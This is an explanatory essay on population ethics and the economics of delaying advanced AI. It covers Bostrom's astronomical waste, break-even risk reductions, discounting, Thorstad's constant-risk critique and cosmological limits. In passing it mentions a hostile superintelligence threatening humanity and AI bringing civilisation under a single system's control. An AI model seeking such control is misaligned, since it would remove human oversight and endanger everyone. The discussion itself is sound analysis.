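# Astronomical waste and the cost of delay compared with extinction

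## Delay, extinction and whose lives count

Astronomical waste is the value lost by leaving the resources of space unused until advanced technology arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it, and a civilisation able to settle space could use that energy to support an enormous number of good lives. Each year of delay means that some of those lives are never lived. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that someone who cares about all these potential lives should put safety ahead of speed, because a species that dies out never settles space.

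The same trade-off arises over advanced AI. A company or government that waits before launching a very powerful system gives researchers time to make it safer, but also postpones any benefits, such as cures for diseases. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) as near-certain doom, and they want a worldwide ban on developing it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that people aren't safe without superintelligence either, since everyone now alive is on course to die of something. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The dispute is therefore partly about how long to wait. The answer depends on how much safety the delay adds and how much is lost by waiting, and that loss varies greatly depending on whose lives are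 counted.

### Comparing risky options

Launching and waiting are both gambles, and the usual way to compare gambles is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker facing a 60% chance of rain must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10 to the walker, staying dry with one is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0. The walker should take the umbrella, because taking it guarantees 5, while leaving it at home gives a 40% chance of 10, an expected value of 4.

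If the values change to 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes stays the same and only the distances between them change. But taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it.

Most people would rank a safe launch soon above an equally safe launch later, and both above extinction. Much of the disagreement about delay is between people who share this ranking but differ on how much worse a late success is than an early one, and how much worse extinction is than either.

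### The break-even risk reduction

To weigh the two gaps against each other, suppose 1,000 patients have a fatal illness. A treatment cures it completely when it works, but it kills one patient in ten. Doctors expect a safer version next year, but 40 of the patients will die of the illness before then.

Treating everyone now saves 900 people. If the doctors wait a year, they will have 960 patients left to treat, and the new version must save 900 of them to match that result. It can therefore kill no more than 60 of the 960, or 6.25%. The risk of the treatment has to fall from 10% to 6.25%, a drop of 3.75 percentage points, to make up for the delay. This drop is the break-even risk reduction, the fall in risk that exactly offsets a delay of a given length. The doctors should wait only if they expect a bigger drop.

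The more patients the illness would kill during the year, the safer the treatment must become to justify waiting. If 100 would die, waiting breaks even only if the treatment becomes perfectly safe, and if more than 100 would die, no improvement is enough. If only one would die, a fall in the treatment's risk of less than a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

Waiting is easier to justify when the starting risk is higher. Suppose the present treatment kills half of those who take it, and 40 patients would again die waiting. Treating now saves 500. To save 500 of the remaining 960, the new version need only bring the risk down to about 47.9%, a reduction of just over two percentage points. This is less than in the first case because a patient who dies waiting now misses only an even chance of a cure. The same rate of medical progress also removes more risk when the risk starts high. A year's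 work that cuts the risk by a fifth would lower it from 10% to 8% in the first case, which is too little to justify the wait, but from 50% to 40% in the second, which is far more than required.

Bostrom uses a similar comparison for superintelligence, in which a patient with severe heart disease must decide whether and when to have a risky bypass operation. He offers it in place of the common comparison with Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play roulette goes home unharmed, but a patient who declines surgery still has heart disease. The right date for the operation depends on factors such as the chance that a more skilful surgeon will become available, how much better life would be afterwards, and the patient's discount rate, which is the percentage by which a benefit's value falls for each year it is delayed. My invented case counts only survivors, so it leaves these factors out.

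In the debate about AI, the danger of the operation corresponds to launch risk, the one-off chance that launching superintelligent AI kills everyone. The danger of leaving the illness untreated corresponds to the mortality hazard, the yearly chance that a living person dies of ordinary causes. The surgeons' improvement corresponds to the rate of safety progress, the fraction by which another year of work reduces launch risk. Humanity also faces background risk, which has no counterpart in the clinic. This is the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than the launch, such as an engineered pandemic. It continues during any delay, so waiting can reduce the danger from AI but still increase the total danger.

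### Two meanings of "astronomical waste"

With AI, much more may be at risk than a group of patients. Technological maturity is the stage at which a civilisation has nearly all the technology that physics allows, including the means to settle space. Delay means reaching that stage later, while an existential catastrophe could prevent it altogether or spoil what comes after.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and such a loss can occur in a future with plenty of people. Beckstead (2014), in *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, cites a scenario of Bostrom's in which evolutionary pressures greatly lower the quality of life of all later generations. The distinction affects the break-even calculation because a delay that makes extinction less likely might do little to prevent a bad but lasting future,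 or the reverse. A percentage point of extinction risk is therefore a different quantity from a percentage point of existential risk.

Writers have used "astronomical waste" both for the cost of delay and for the loss from extinction. Bostrom coined it for the cost of delay, and his 2003 paper is subtitled "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development". But the paper's best-known conclusion is about existential risk, which may be why the phrase's meaning shifted. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, writes of the expected astronomical waste "if humanity were rendered extinct by a sudden asteroid impact", which would be a permanent loss rather than a delay. The definition in the *Astronomical waste* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of these arguments developed, refers to opportunities lost by not colonising the universe, which fits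 either meaning.

The *Astronomical waste* page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, distinguishes the cost of delayed expansion from the cost of failed or flawed expansion. It suggests the term "astronomical stakes" for what a catastrophe would destroy, which would leave "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay.

The ambiguity matters because limiting the cost of delay is a reason to hurry, while avoiding extinction is a reason to slow down if slowing down reduces the risk. Knowing only that the waste is astronomical doesn't help in choosing between them, because both losses can be huge in absolute terms while one is tiny compared with the other. From here on, "astronomical waste" means the cost of delay, as Bostrom originally used it, and not the loss from extinction.

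### The total view and the person-affecting view

How much is lost through delay or extinction depends on whether lives that have not begun count. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, expresses total well-being as the number of people multiplied by their average well-being. In its example, a world with 100 people at a well-being level of 10 is as good as one with 200 people at a level of 5. A new person with a happy life makes the world better on this view, even apart from any joy the parents feel, so every good life that extinction prevents counts as a loss.

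Those who hold a person-affecting view reject that last step, because they think outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people. *Population Ethics* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". The version of this view that matters most for the timing of AI counts mainly the people alive today.

Bostrom explains why a view about effects on people leaves out nearly everyone who will ever live. An action big enough to change the course of the future also changes who is conceived, if only because different sperm fertilise different eggs. An early launch and a late launch would lead to two different sets of future people. Hardly anyone in either set would have existed under the other choice, so hardly any of them are better or worse off because of it. The people the choice can help or harm are those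 who already exist, along with some who are now embryos or fetuses.

Longtermism is a claim about priorities, and it is easy to confuse with the total view. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe it roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is among the most important moral tasks people now have. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend a bolder version, that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future. They define the far future as everything from a surprisingly distant date onwards, say 100 years from the decision.

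The total view gives longtermists an obvious reason to care about extinction, but longtermism does not depend on that view. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the 2021 paper, extinction would seem much less bad on a person-affecting approach, but the case for strong longtermism would still hold because preventing extinction is only one way to affect the far future. Greaves and MacAskill also consider trying to influence which lasting condition a surviving civilisation ends up in. A longtermist could therefore doubt that preventing extinction should be the top priority.

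The two views can differ greatly on delay, as the invented patients show. Suppose the 1,000 patients are the whole of an isolated people, and the treatment either cures them all or, again with a one-in-ten chance, kills them all. For someone who counts only the patients, the arithmetic is the same as before. Treating now saves 900 people on average, and a year's wait is justified only if the risk falls by at least 3.75 percentage points. For someone who also counts their descendants over thousands of generations, a fall of a tiny fraction of a percentage point is enough. The 40 deaths during the year need hardly affect the number of descendants, since the other 960 can have children and the population can recover, but if the treatment kills everyone, there are no descendants.

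On the total view, extinction destroys the entire future while a delay loses only a tiny fraction of it, so Bostrom could judge that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. If only people alive today count, extinction deprives them of the rest of their lives, and a long delay does the same to many of them, because they die before the technology arrives. This second loss is large only if the technology could keep living people alive for much longer than they can now expect. Bostrom stated this condition in 2003, writing that if nobody now living could survive long enough to benefit, a person-affecting utilitarian would still have good reason to prevent extinction but no special reason to hurry.

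## The expected-value argument that delay costs almost nothing

Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a ten-million-year delay has an odd structure. In the first two sections of his 2003 paper, he makes delay look like the greatest loss anywhere, but in the third he concludes that it hardly matters.

### Lives lost per second

Bostrom starts by assuming that the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes ours, contains about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. He then estimates how many people those stars could support, first if the people are simulated and then if they are biological.

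Simulated people would be computer programs that reproduce the workings of a human brain closely enough to have experiences like ours. Bostrom cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer using the resources of one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A typical estimate for a human brain is 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and he thinks that simulating the brain's surroundings would add little. One star could therefore run 10²⁵ minds at once, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each life lasts about a century, every century in which the stars go unused means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has roughly 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom gives as 10²⁹.

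The biological version does not assume such computers. Bostrom supposes that an average star could sustain about ten billion human beings, which makes 10²³ people across the supercluster. The same division gives about 3 × 10¹³ lives per second, which is the basis for his figure of "over ten trillion".

Bostrom also quotes a much larger loss of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but he does not rely on it. That figure is based on an estimate by the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, who calculated the loss from the rate at which entropy increases. The estimate assumes that a civilisation could have used all the lost entropy, although no known technology comes close to doing so. *Forecast for the next eon* (Ćirković, 2004) describes the underlying model as greatly simplified. Bostrom's later figures are also larger. According to the EA Forum, he has estimated that humanity could eventually reach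 between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars, enough for about 10³⁵ biological people or 10⁵⁸ digital minds in total.

Newberry points out in *How many lives does the future hold* that Bostrom's figures describe how many people could exist, not how many to expect. One would have to multiply by the chance that humanity ever settles all those stars to get an expected number, and nobody knows that chance. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter so long as they are huge.

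The 10²⁹ people "lost per second" of delay would have lived at the end of the period when the supercluster is fully settled. If everything happens one second later, that period begins one second later, but the stars still burn out at the same time, so it is one second shorter. These people are not missing from the present, because nobody could have filled the supercluster by now, however fast technology had advanced. Even the nearest big cluster of galaxies is about 50 million light years away.

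### From speed to safety

Taken alone, these counts favour haste. Bringing settlement forward by one second would add more than 10²⁹ lives, or 10¹³ on the cautious estimate, and Bostrom remarks that few other philanthropic causes could match this. He acknowledges that this looks like a utilitarian argument for the greatest possible urgency.

The counts leave out the chance that settlement never happens. Bostrom adds this chance in his third section, where he compares the lifespan of galaxies, which is billions of years, with the delays that people could realistically cause or prevent, which last years or decades. He concludes that even the slightest effect on whether settlement happens outweighs any effect on when it happens. For a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

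If the settled period lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries, the supercluster could hold 10⁴⁵ simulated lives over that time. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is then worth 10⁴³ expected lives. At 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, delay would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or ten million years, to lose as many. With biological people, the total is 10³⁰ lives, one percentage point is worth 10²⁸, and the loss per second is 3 × 10¹³, which again gives ten million years.

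The choice between speed and safety therefore depends on the ratio of the delay to the length of the future, and not on the size of the population. Bostrom's two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand trillion, but both justify the same delay for a given reduction in risk, and Ćirković's would too. The size of the population does affect whether the far future matters more than present problems such as poverty or disease.

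### Deriving the ten million years

Bostrom states the ten-million-year figure without setting out a calculation, but it follows from a simple one. Suppose a mature civilisation would produce value at a steady rate for L years, and that something outside its control, such as the death of the stars, fixes the date at which this ends. A delay of T years then loses a fraction T/L of the total. Let p be the chance of reaching maturity if nobody delays, and let r be the amount by which the delay raises that chance. An existential catastrophe counts as zero. Waiting breaks even when

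(p + r) × (L − T) = p × L

which rearranges to r = p × T/(L − T). When T is tiny compared with L, this is very nearly p × T/L.

This is the same calculation as for the invented patients, with T/L in place of the 40 in 1,000 who died waiting, but the fraction is much smaller. If L is a billion years and T is one year, the break-even risk reduction is at most about one in a billion, or 0.0000001 percentage points. A ten-year pause would need to lower the risk by one in 100 million.

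Solving the formula for T gives the longest delay that a given reduction in risk can justify, T = r × L/(p + r). For a reduction of one percentage point, r is 0.01. Since p + r is a probability and cannot exceed 1, T is at least 0.01 × L, which is ten million years if L is one billion. If the delay raised the chance of survival from 50% to 51%, it could last nearly twenty million years. Bostrom says "over" ten million years because T can exceed this minimum and because galaxies last for billions of years, which makes L larger.

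The main input is L, and reasonable values for it vary widely. Greaves and MacAskill list some candidates. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species, it has a little over 200,000 years left. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and ordinary star formation may continue for trillions. On the shortest of these timelines, a year of delay loses one part in 200,000 of the future's value, so to be worthwhile it must cut the risk by up to 0.0005 percentage points. That is five thousand times Bostrom's threshold, but still far smaller than any change in risk that a forecaster could hope to detect.

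The steady flow is also an assumption. The philosopher Toby Ord examines others in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, where he plots the value humanity produces at each moment as a curve and treats the area under it as the value of the whole future. Delaying the curve by a year, with the end date fixed, removes a year at the final level of value and adds a year at the present level. The loss is the difference between the two, and it does not grow with the length of the future, whereas the benefit of surviving does. Bostrom's T/L is the special case in which the curve climbs quickly to a long plateau and the present level is negligible.

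Suppose instead that value rises with the volume settlers occupy as they spread outwards in all directions. That volume grows with the cube of time, a shape Ord suggests as one possibility. Under cubic growth, the last year is worth four times the average year, so a year's delay loses 4/L of the total. The break-even reduction rises from one in a billion to four in a billion. Overturning Bostrom's conclusion would require a far more extreme shape, with most of the future's value in a brief, very high peak just before a fixed deadline.

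The end date may not be fixed. If humanity ends its own future, for example by inventing a technology that destroys it, delaying everything by a year may also delay the end by a year. The delay would then add a year at the present level without shortening the mature period. Ord finds that on this simplest model an advance in progress makes the future slightly worse, provided that life at present is good on balance, and so a delay makes it slightly better. The loss from delay that Bostrom calculated occurs only to the extent that outside events, such as stars dying or galaxies receding, set the end date.

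Ord also points out that speeding up progress is hard. Advancing all of civilisation by one year might take about as much work as everyone alive does in a year. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, that advance would be worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving present dangers, which looks much easier to achieve. The comparison does not require the catastrophe to be total. If a tenth of the future's value remained afterwards, preventing the catastrophe would be worth 10% less.

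### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

The universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies are passing permanently out of reach. Bostrom's comparison leaves this out, because it treats the supercluster as a fixed stock of stars that burn for a limited time. The loss from delay could therefore be much larger than T/L, and this can be checked.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates the size of what he calls the affectable universe, the region that anything leaving Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach. Its radius is 16.5 billion light years, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies. Each year the radius shrinks by about one light year. (These distances ignore the stretching of space, so that a galaxy keeps roughly the same distance over time.)

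Each year, the radius of the reachable region shrinks by one light year in 16.5 billion. The volume of a sphere varies with the cube of its radius, so a small proportional fall in the radius causes three times that fall in the volume, which here is one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year, which amounts to thousands of stars every second. By his figures, a delay of a million years would lose 0.02% of the galaxies within reach, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain, because gravity holds them together.

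These percentages are almost the same for slower ships. A fleet limited to a tenth of the speed of light would reach a thousandth as much matter, but each year of delay would reduce that amount by about the same percentage.

Ord's figure implies a smaller loss from delay than Bostrom's own numbers do. Under the break-even formula, a one-year delay now needs to reduce existential risk by at most one in 5 billion, or 0.00000002 percentage points, to be worthwhile, and a reduction of one full percentage point would justify a delay of about 50 million years. Ord draws the same conclusion, and adds that a year's delay would also be worthwhile if it improved the speed of spacecraft, or the quality of what civilisation went on to do in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion. In *The precipice* (2020), he considers whether the loss of whole galaxies every year calls for a "grand strategy of haste",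 and answers that the relative reduction in humanity's potential is what matters, and that this reduction is slow.

Christiano (2013), in *Astronomical waste*, estimated a similar loss using almost no astronomy. He argued that because the universe is more than 10 billion years old, delay loses at most about one part in 10 billion a year. Ord's estimate is roughly double that bound, but a factor of two makes no difference to a decision about pausing a technology for a decade.

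Delay causes two kinds of loss, since stars burn while galaxies recede, and a cautious calculation would add them together. Assuming a billion years of starlight, the total is about 1.2 parts in a billion per year. The burning may matter less than Bostrom's image of suns heating "empty rooms" implies. The smallest stars will last for trillions of years. Stars also radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, according to Ord, while matter falling into a black hole can give off 5.7% of its mass. A civilisation able to use that process would lose little from the starlight that had already escaped.

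A civilisation trying to run as many simulated lives as possible might gather its resources and wait before using them. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe cools as it expands. Ord reports that in 500 billion years the background temperature could be a trillionth of what it is now, so the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation. On that strategy, the figure of 10²⁹ lives per second does not measure the loss from a delay, because the civilisation would not run those lives for hundreds of billions of years anyway. Ord treats the trillionfold gain as an upper bound, since perhaps no hardware would work reliably at such temperatures, and other physicists have disputed whether the strategy saves anything.

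All of Ord's figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Results from DESI, a large survey of galaxies, hint that the density may have changed over the past ten billion years, as The Debrief's *Death by Dark Energy* describes. If dark energy weakens enough for the acceleration to stop, there is no limit on how many galaxies travellers could eventually reach, and delay loses less. If it strengthens, the expansion could one day tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms in what cosmologists call a Big Rip, which would leave an ambitious civilisation less time. But even a Big Rip only a billion years away would raise the yearly loss only to about Bostrom's original figure of one in a billion.

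### If other civilisations get there first

We could lose matter to other civilisations as well as to the recession of galaxies. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that the larger the region one considers, the less certain it is that no other civilisation will have settled part of it before us.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, try to quantify this. If life must pass through several very unlikely steps before it produces a civilisation, most civilisations should appear late in the universe's history, on planets around long-lived stars. They estimate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, except under restrictive assumptions, so humanity looks strangely early. They explain this by proposing that "grabby" civilisations expand quickly and prevent newcomers from arising in the space they occupy.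 This sets a deadline, and any species that finds itself in an empty-looking universe must have appeared before it.

One model of grabby alien civilisations uses three pieces of evidence: the timing of major events in the Earth's history, the date of humanity's appearance and the absence of visible alien territory in the sky. It implies that these civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humanity could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

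On these estimates, humanity's share is far smaller than Ord's 20 billion galaxies, and neighbours would be claiming its edges. To estimate roughly how much a delay would lose, suppose both sides expand at the same speed and would meet after 200 million years. If humanity starts a year late, the meeting place moves towards us by half the distance each side covers in a year. The radius of our region shrinks by one part in 400 million, and its volume by about one part in 130 million. If the two sides would instead meet after 2 billion years, the volume shrinks by one part in 1.3 billion.

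| What limits the future | Share lost per year of delay | Delay worth one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity lasts 200,000 years | 1 in 200,000 | 2,000 years |
| Neighbours met after 200 million years | 1 in 130 million | 1.3 million years |
| Cubic growth, ending after a billion years | 1 in 250 million | 2.5 million years |
| Steady flow for a billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
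| Neighbours met after 2 billion years | 1 in 1.3 billion | 13 million years |
| Cosmic expansion alone | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |

Competition can make us lose nearly forty times as much of the future per year of delay as cosmic expansion does, but cutting extinction risk by less than a millionth of a percentage point would still make up for a year's delay. We would lose a whole percentage point of the future in one year only if the neighbours were about 150 years from meeting us.

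Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilisations expand very fast partly because nobody has seen their territory, an inference that depends on the territory being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that expansion may instead be quiet, which would make an empty sky weaker evidence of how far away these civilisations are. Ord describes how a civilisation could hide by putting off any conspicuous activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer warn others. These possibilities make the distance much more uncertain, but in a universe billions of years old it would be a remarkable coincidence for the frontier to be only a century or two away.

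On an impartial total view, matter that aliens settle isn't wasted if alien lives are good. Human extinction would then leave our region empty only until aliens arrived, so it would amount to a delay of perhaps 200 million to 2 billion years, which is much less bad than losing everything. A one-year delay would break even if it reduced extinction risk by very roughly one in 200 million to one in 2 billion, which is in the same range as the other estimates. Someone who expects alien lives to be worthless, or worse, would keep the figures in the table.

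### The assumptions, and the 2013 restatement

The first moral premise Bostrom states for his conclusion is that future lives would be worth living. He considers this a modest assumption, because people commonly judge present lives worthwhile, and a civilisation capable of settling a supercluster could probably secure at least the minimum conditions for a good life. If most future lives were miserable, both delay and extinction would count as gains.

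Bostrom also assumes that value is aggregative, meaning that one person's welfare does not count for less because many other people are happy too, and that welfare does not count for less because it comes later. These assumptions do not require a narrow utilitarian idea of welfare. He says the argument works equally well for someone who values meaningful relationships, noble character or individual expression, as long as these add up across people. If diversity is part of what matters, a growing population may add less and less of it, but the argument still works as long as some other significant part of value adds up. He thinks the conclusion would also still hold with some discounting of the future, though how much is disputed.

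The claim that delay wastes an enormous amount of value requires aggregation at full strength, but the claim that safety matters more than speed requires much less. If additional people count for less once very many have already lived, then the final years of a long future, which are the years a delay removes, add very little. Extinction would be a smaller loss than on the total view, but a delay would lose an even smaller share of the future's value than T/L. A sceptic about huge populations can therefore reject the 10²⁹ lives and still agree with Bostrom about priorities. The conclusion about priorities does change if people who would not otherwise exist do not count at all, and Bostrom gives a modified version for those who hold that view.

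Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, restated the case but shifted the emphasis from the cost of delay to the value of survival. He argues that on many theories of value, even relatively small reductions in net existential risk have enormous expected value. He recommends a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule ignores when a good outcome arrives, and the 2003 calculation shows why ignoring timing loses little.

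The case for survival also holds if humanity never settles space. If a billion people were alive at any time and each lived a hundred years, 10¹⁶ people would live on Earth over the next billion years. Cutting extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. L is still a billion years, so the loss from delay is as small relative to the loss from extinction on one planet as it is in a supercluster.

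The reduction in risk must be net because a pause also prolongs humanity's exposure to background risk. The ten-million-year figure is therefore best read as the delay that such a reduction would be worth, not as a period anyone could safely wait.

A pause might change the risk of permanent stagnation as well as the risk of extinction. A civilisation that stopped developing and never started again would have suffered an existential catastrophe, even if its people lived comfortably for a billion years. If a one-year pause had a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming permanent, that chance alone would reduce expected value by about as much as the lost year. A one-in-a-thousand chance would reduce it by as much as a million years of delay. On the total view, then, the lost time matters very little, and the case for or against a particular pause depends almost wholly on whether it makes a permanent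 disaster of any kind more or less likely.

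## Theoretical objections to the ratio between delay and extinction

Bostrom's figure of ten million years depends on a very small yearly loss, meaning the share of the future's value that a year of delay removes. If survival is otherwise nearly certain, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to 1% divided by the yearly loss, and a longer delay if survival is less likely. The yearly loss is about one in a billion when estimated from the burning of stars, and one in 5 billion when estimated from receding galaxies. Several critics accept that future people count but think the yearly loss is millions of times larger, while Ord gives a reason it could be even smaller.

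### Discounting

If every benefit counts for 1% less for each year it lies in the future, a one-year delay removes about 1% of the value of a mature civilisation's history, because it pushes that whole history a year further off. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is then worth about one year of delay if success is nearly certain, or two years if the chance of success is only a half. The length of the future and the speed of settlement don't affect this result, because the delay postpones every benefit by the same amount.

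A discount rate of 1% is low by the standards of public policy. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that economists often use rates of several per cent a year to value the harms of climate change. At 3%, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only four months.

Much of the usual discount rate is there because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them. This is a reason to discount money, but not well-being. Two other reasons could apply to well-being itself. One is the risk that future benefits never arrive. The other is the view that benefits matter less simply because they come later, which economists call pure time preference.

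Many philosophers find pure time preference hard to defend because the discount compounds. At 1% a year, one death today outweighs about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now, or 10⁴³ deaths ten thousand years from now. On Bostrom's figures, 10⁴³ is the number of lives at stake in one percentage point of extinction risk. By the same rule, someone living a thousand years ago could have given about 21,000 people alive today the same weight as one contemporary.

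Some recent defenders of discounting appeal to partiality, arguing that we may care more about people who are close to us. This may justify favouring our grandchildren over strangers, but it gives little reason for a discount that keeps compounding at the same rate, because our ties to people born in the year 5000 are about as weak as our ties to people born in the year 6000. People may also discount their own later years, as Bostrom (2026) allows in his models, but that preference concerns only their own lives.

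In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord writes that if faster progress leaves less value overall and looks good only because of the discount rate, the case for it amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

The ten-million-year figure does not hold under pure time preference, even at a tiny rate. At a rate of one in a million per year, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only ten thousand years. That is still far longer than any pause now under discussion, so Bostrom was right that his priorities hold under some discounting, but they do not hold at the rates economists normally use.

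### A risk that never goes away

Thorstad reaches a similar result without any time preference. His simplest model, which builds on Ord's work, gives every century of human existence the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of completing the first century, a 64% chance of completing the second, and so on. These chances add up to an expected future of four centuries. If the risk is 0.1%, the expected future is nearly a thousand centuries.

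People who survive this century thanks to our efforts face another 20% risk in the next. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth only one extra century of human life at its present value, and removing one percentage point is worth a twentieth of that, or five years. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Thorstad concludes that people who think the risk is very high weaken their own case for reducing it, because a high risk also implies a short future.

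A constant extinction risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% per year. Delaying maturity by one year therefore removes about 0.22% of the expected future, and reducing extinction risk by one percentage point offsets a delay of about four and a half years.

Thorstad tries several ways of restoring an enormous value to survival, including letting the value of each century grow and considering actions that reduce risk in every future century at once. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, this century is worth half a century if value grows in proportion to time, and about 60 centuries if it grows with the cube of time. Making the same cut in all centuries is worth only five-ninths of a century if value does not grow. Growth does not change the ratio between delay and extinction, for the same reason that discounting does not.

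The same problem affects Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, counting only future people on Earth. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) points out that this treats a billion years of danger as a single risk. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, the risk must stay below about two in a million per century. If the risk is 20% per century, the expected number of future people falls from Bostrom's 10¹⁶ to four billion.

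Thorstad also thinks that longtermists confuse the number of people a planet could hold with the number who will be born. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people ever live. About 130 million babies are now born each year. If each year of delay means that one year's births miss the benefits of advanced technology, it affects about half a per cent of all future people, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would make up for roughly two years of delay. But the projection assumes that the technology never changes how many people there are, and Thorstad himself remarks that digital populations might be much more likely than humans to expand.

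One reply is that nobody knows the steady annual risk of extinction, and lower risks count for more when averaging the expected length of the future over the possibilities. The economist Nicholas Stern used a risk of 0.1% a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks this is at least ten times too high. Stern's figure gives an expected future of 1,000 years, and a tenth of it gives 10,000. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, so reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 55 years.

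Much smaller doubts about the risk have much larger effects. Suppose someone is 99% sure of Thorstad's risk of 20% a century but gives a 1% chance to a steady risk of one in a billion per year. The expected future is then about ten million years, and reducing extinction risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 100,000 years. This averaging works only if the lower risk would apply to the present as well as the distant future, so it doesn't help those who are sure that this century is dangerous.

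### What ends the dangerous period

Defenders of the ratio usually argue that the danger of extinction is temporary. In their view, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and will be fairly safe if it survives this "time of perils". Thorstad traces this view to the astronomer Carl Sagan.

Thorstad agrees that this could make survival enormously valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. Suppose again that we can cut this century's risk from 20% to 18%. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, the cut is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the later risk is 0.01%, the cut is worth 160 centuries. But if the danger lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth only about a tenth of a century at either level of later risk, because humanity will almost certainly die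 out before the danger ends. For humanity to expect the billion years in Bostrom's calculation, the later risk has to be about one in ten million per century.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk too weak. A world government would have a reason to protect everybody, but China and India each already contain over 15% of humanity, so uniting the world's countries would multiply their incentive to protect people by less than seven. Colonies on other planets would protect against asteroids, which are a small part of the risk, but would offer less protection against a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably reach Mars too.

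For lack of space, he leaves out the argument that matters most here, which is that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by bringing civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage the other risks.

If a successful launch is what ends the danger, the future may be as long as Bostrom supposed, but delay still causes a large loss. Each year of waiting removes one year's share of the mature future and exposes humanity to a year of danger that the launch would have prevented. The yearly loss is roughly the sum of that share and the year's risk. With a billion years ahead, the share is tiny, but the risk is as high as today's background risk.

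| What happens to a risk of 20% a century | Length of the future | Delay worth one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| It never falls | About 450 years on average | 4.5 years |
| It almost vanishes after a successful launch | Up to a billion years | 4.5 years |
| It almost vanishes at a fixed date, with or without a launch | Up to a billion years | 10 million years |

The time-of-perils reply therefore restores the value of survival in the second and third cases, but makes the loss from delay small again only in the third. Someone who wants to keep Bostrom's ratio despite a high present risk has to believe that the other dangers will go away by themselves, or through work that a pause in AI would not interrupt.

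### Danger during the wait

A simple model from 2021 shows how long to wait before a launch when a successful one would end the background risk. It assumes that the only aim is to maximise the chance of reaching a good future. That chance is S(t) × a(t), where S(t) is the chance that humanity is still alive at time t and a(t) is the chance that a launch at that time succeeds.

If the background risk is b per year, S shrinks by the fraction b each year. Waiting helps as long as a grows by a larger fraction than that. The best time to launch comes when the two are equal:

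a′(t)/a(t) = b

where a′(t) is the yearly gain in the chance of success. Now suppose that safety work removes a fraction k of the remaining launch risk each year. The yearly gain is then k times the launch risk, and the equation gives the launch risk at which waiting should stop:

launch risk = b/(k + b)

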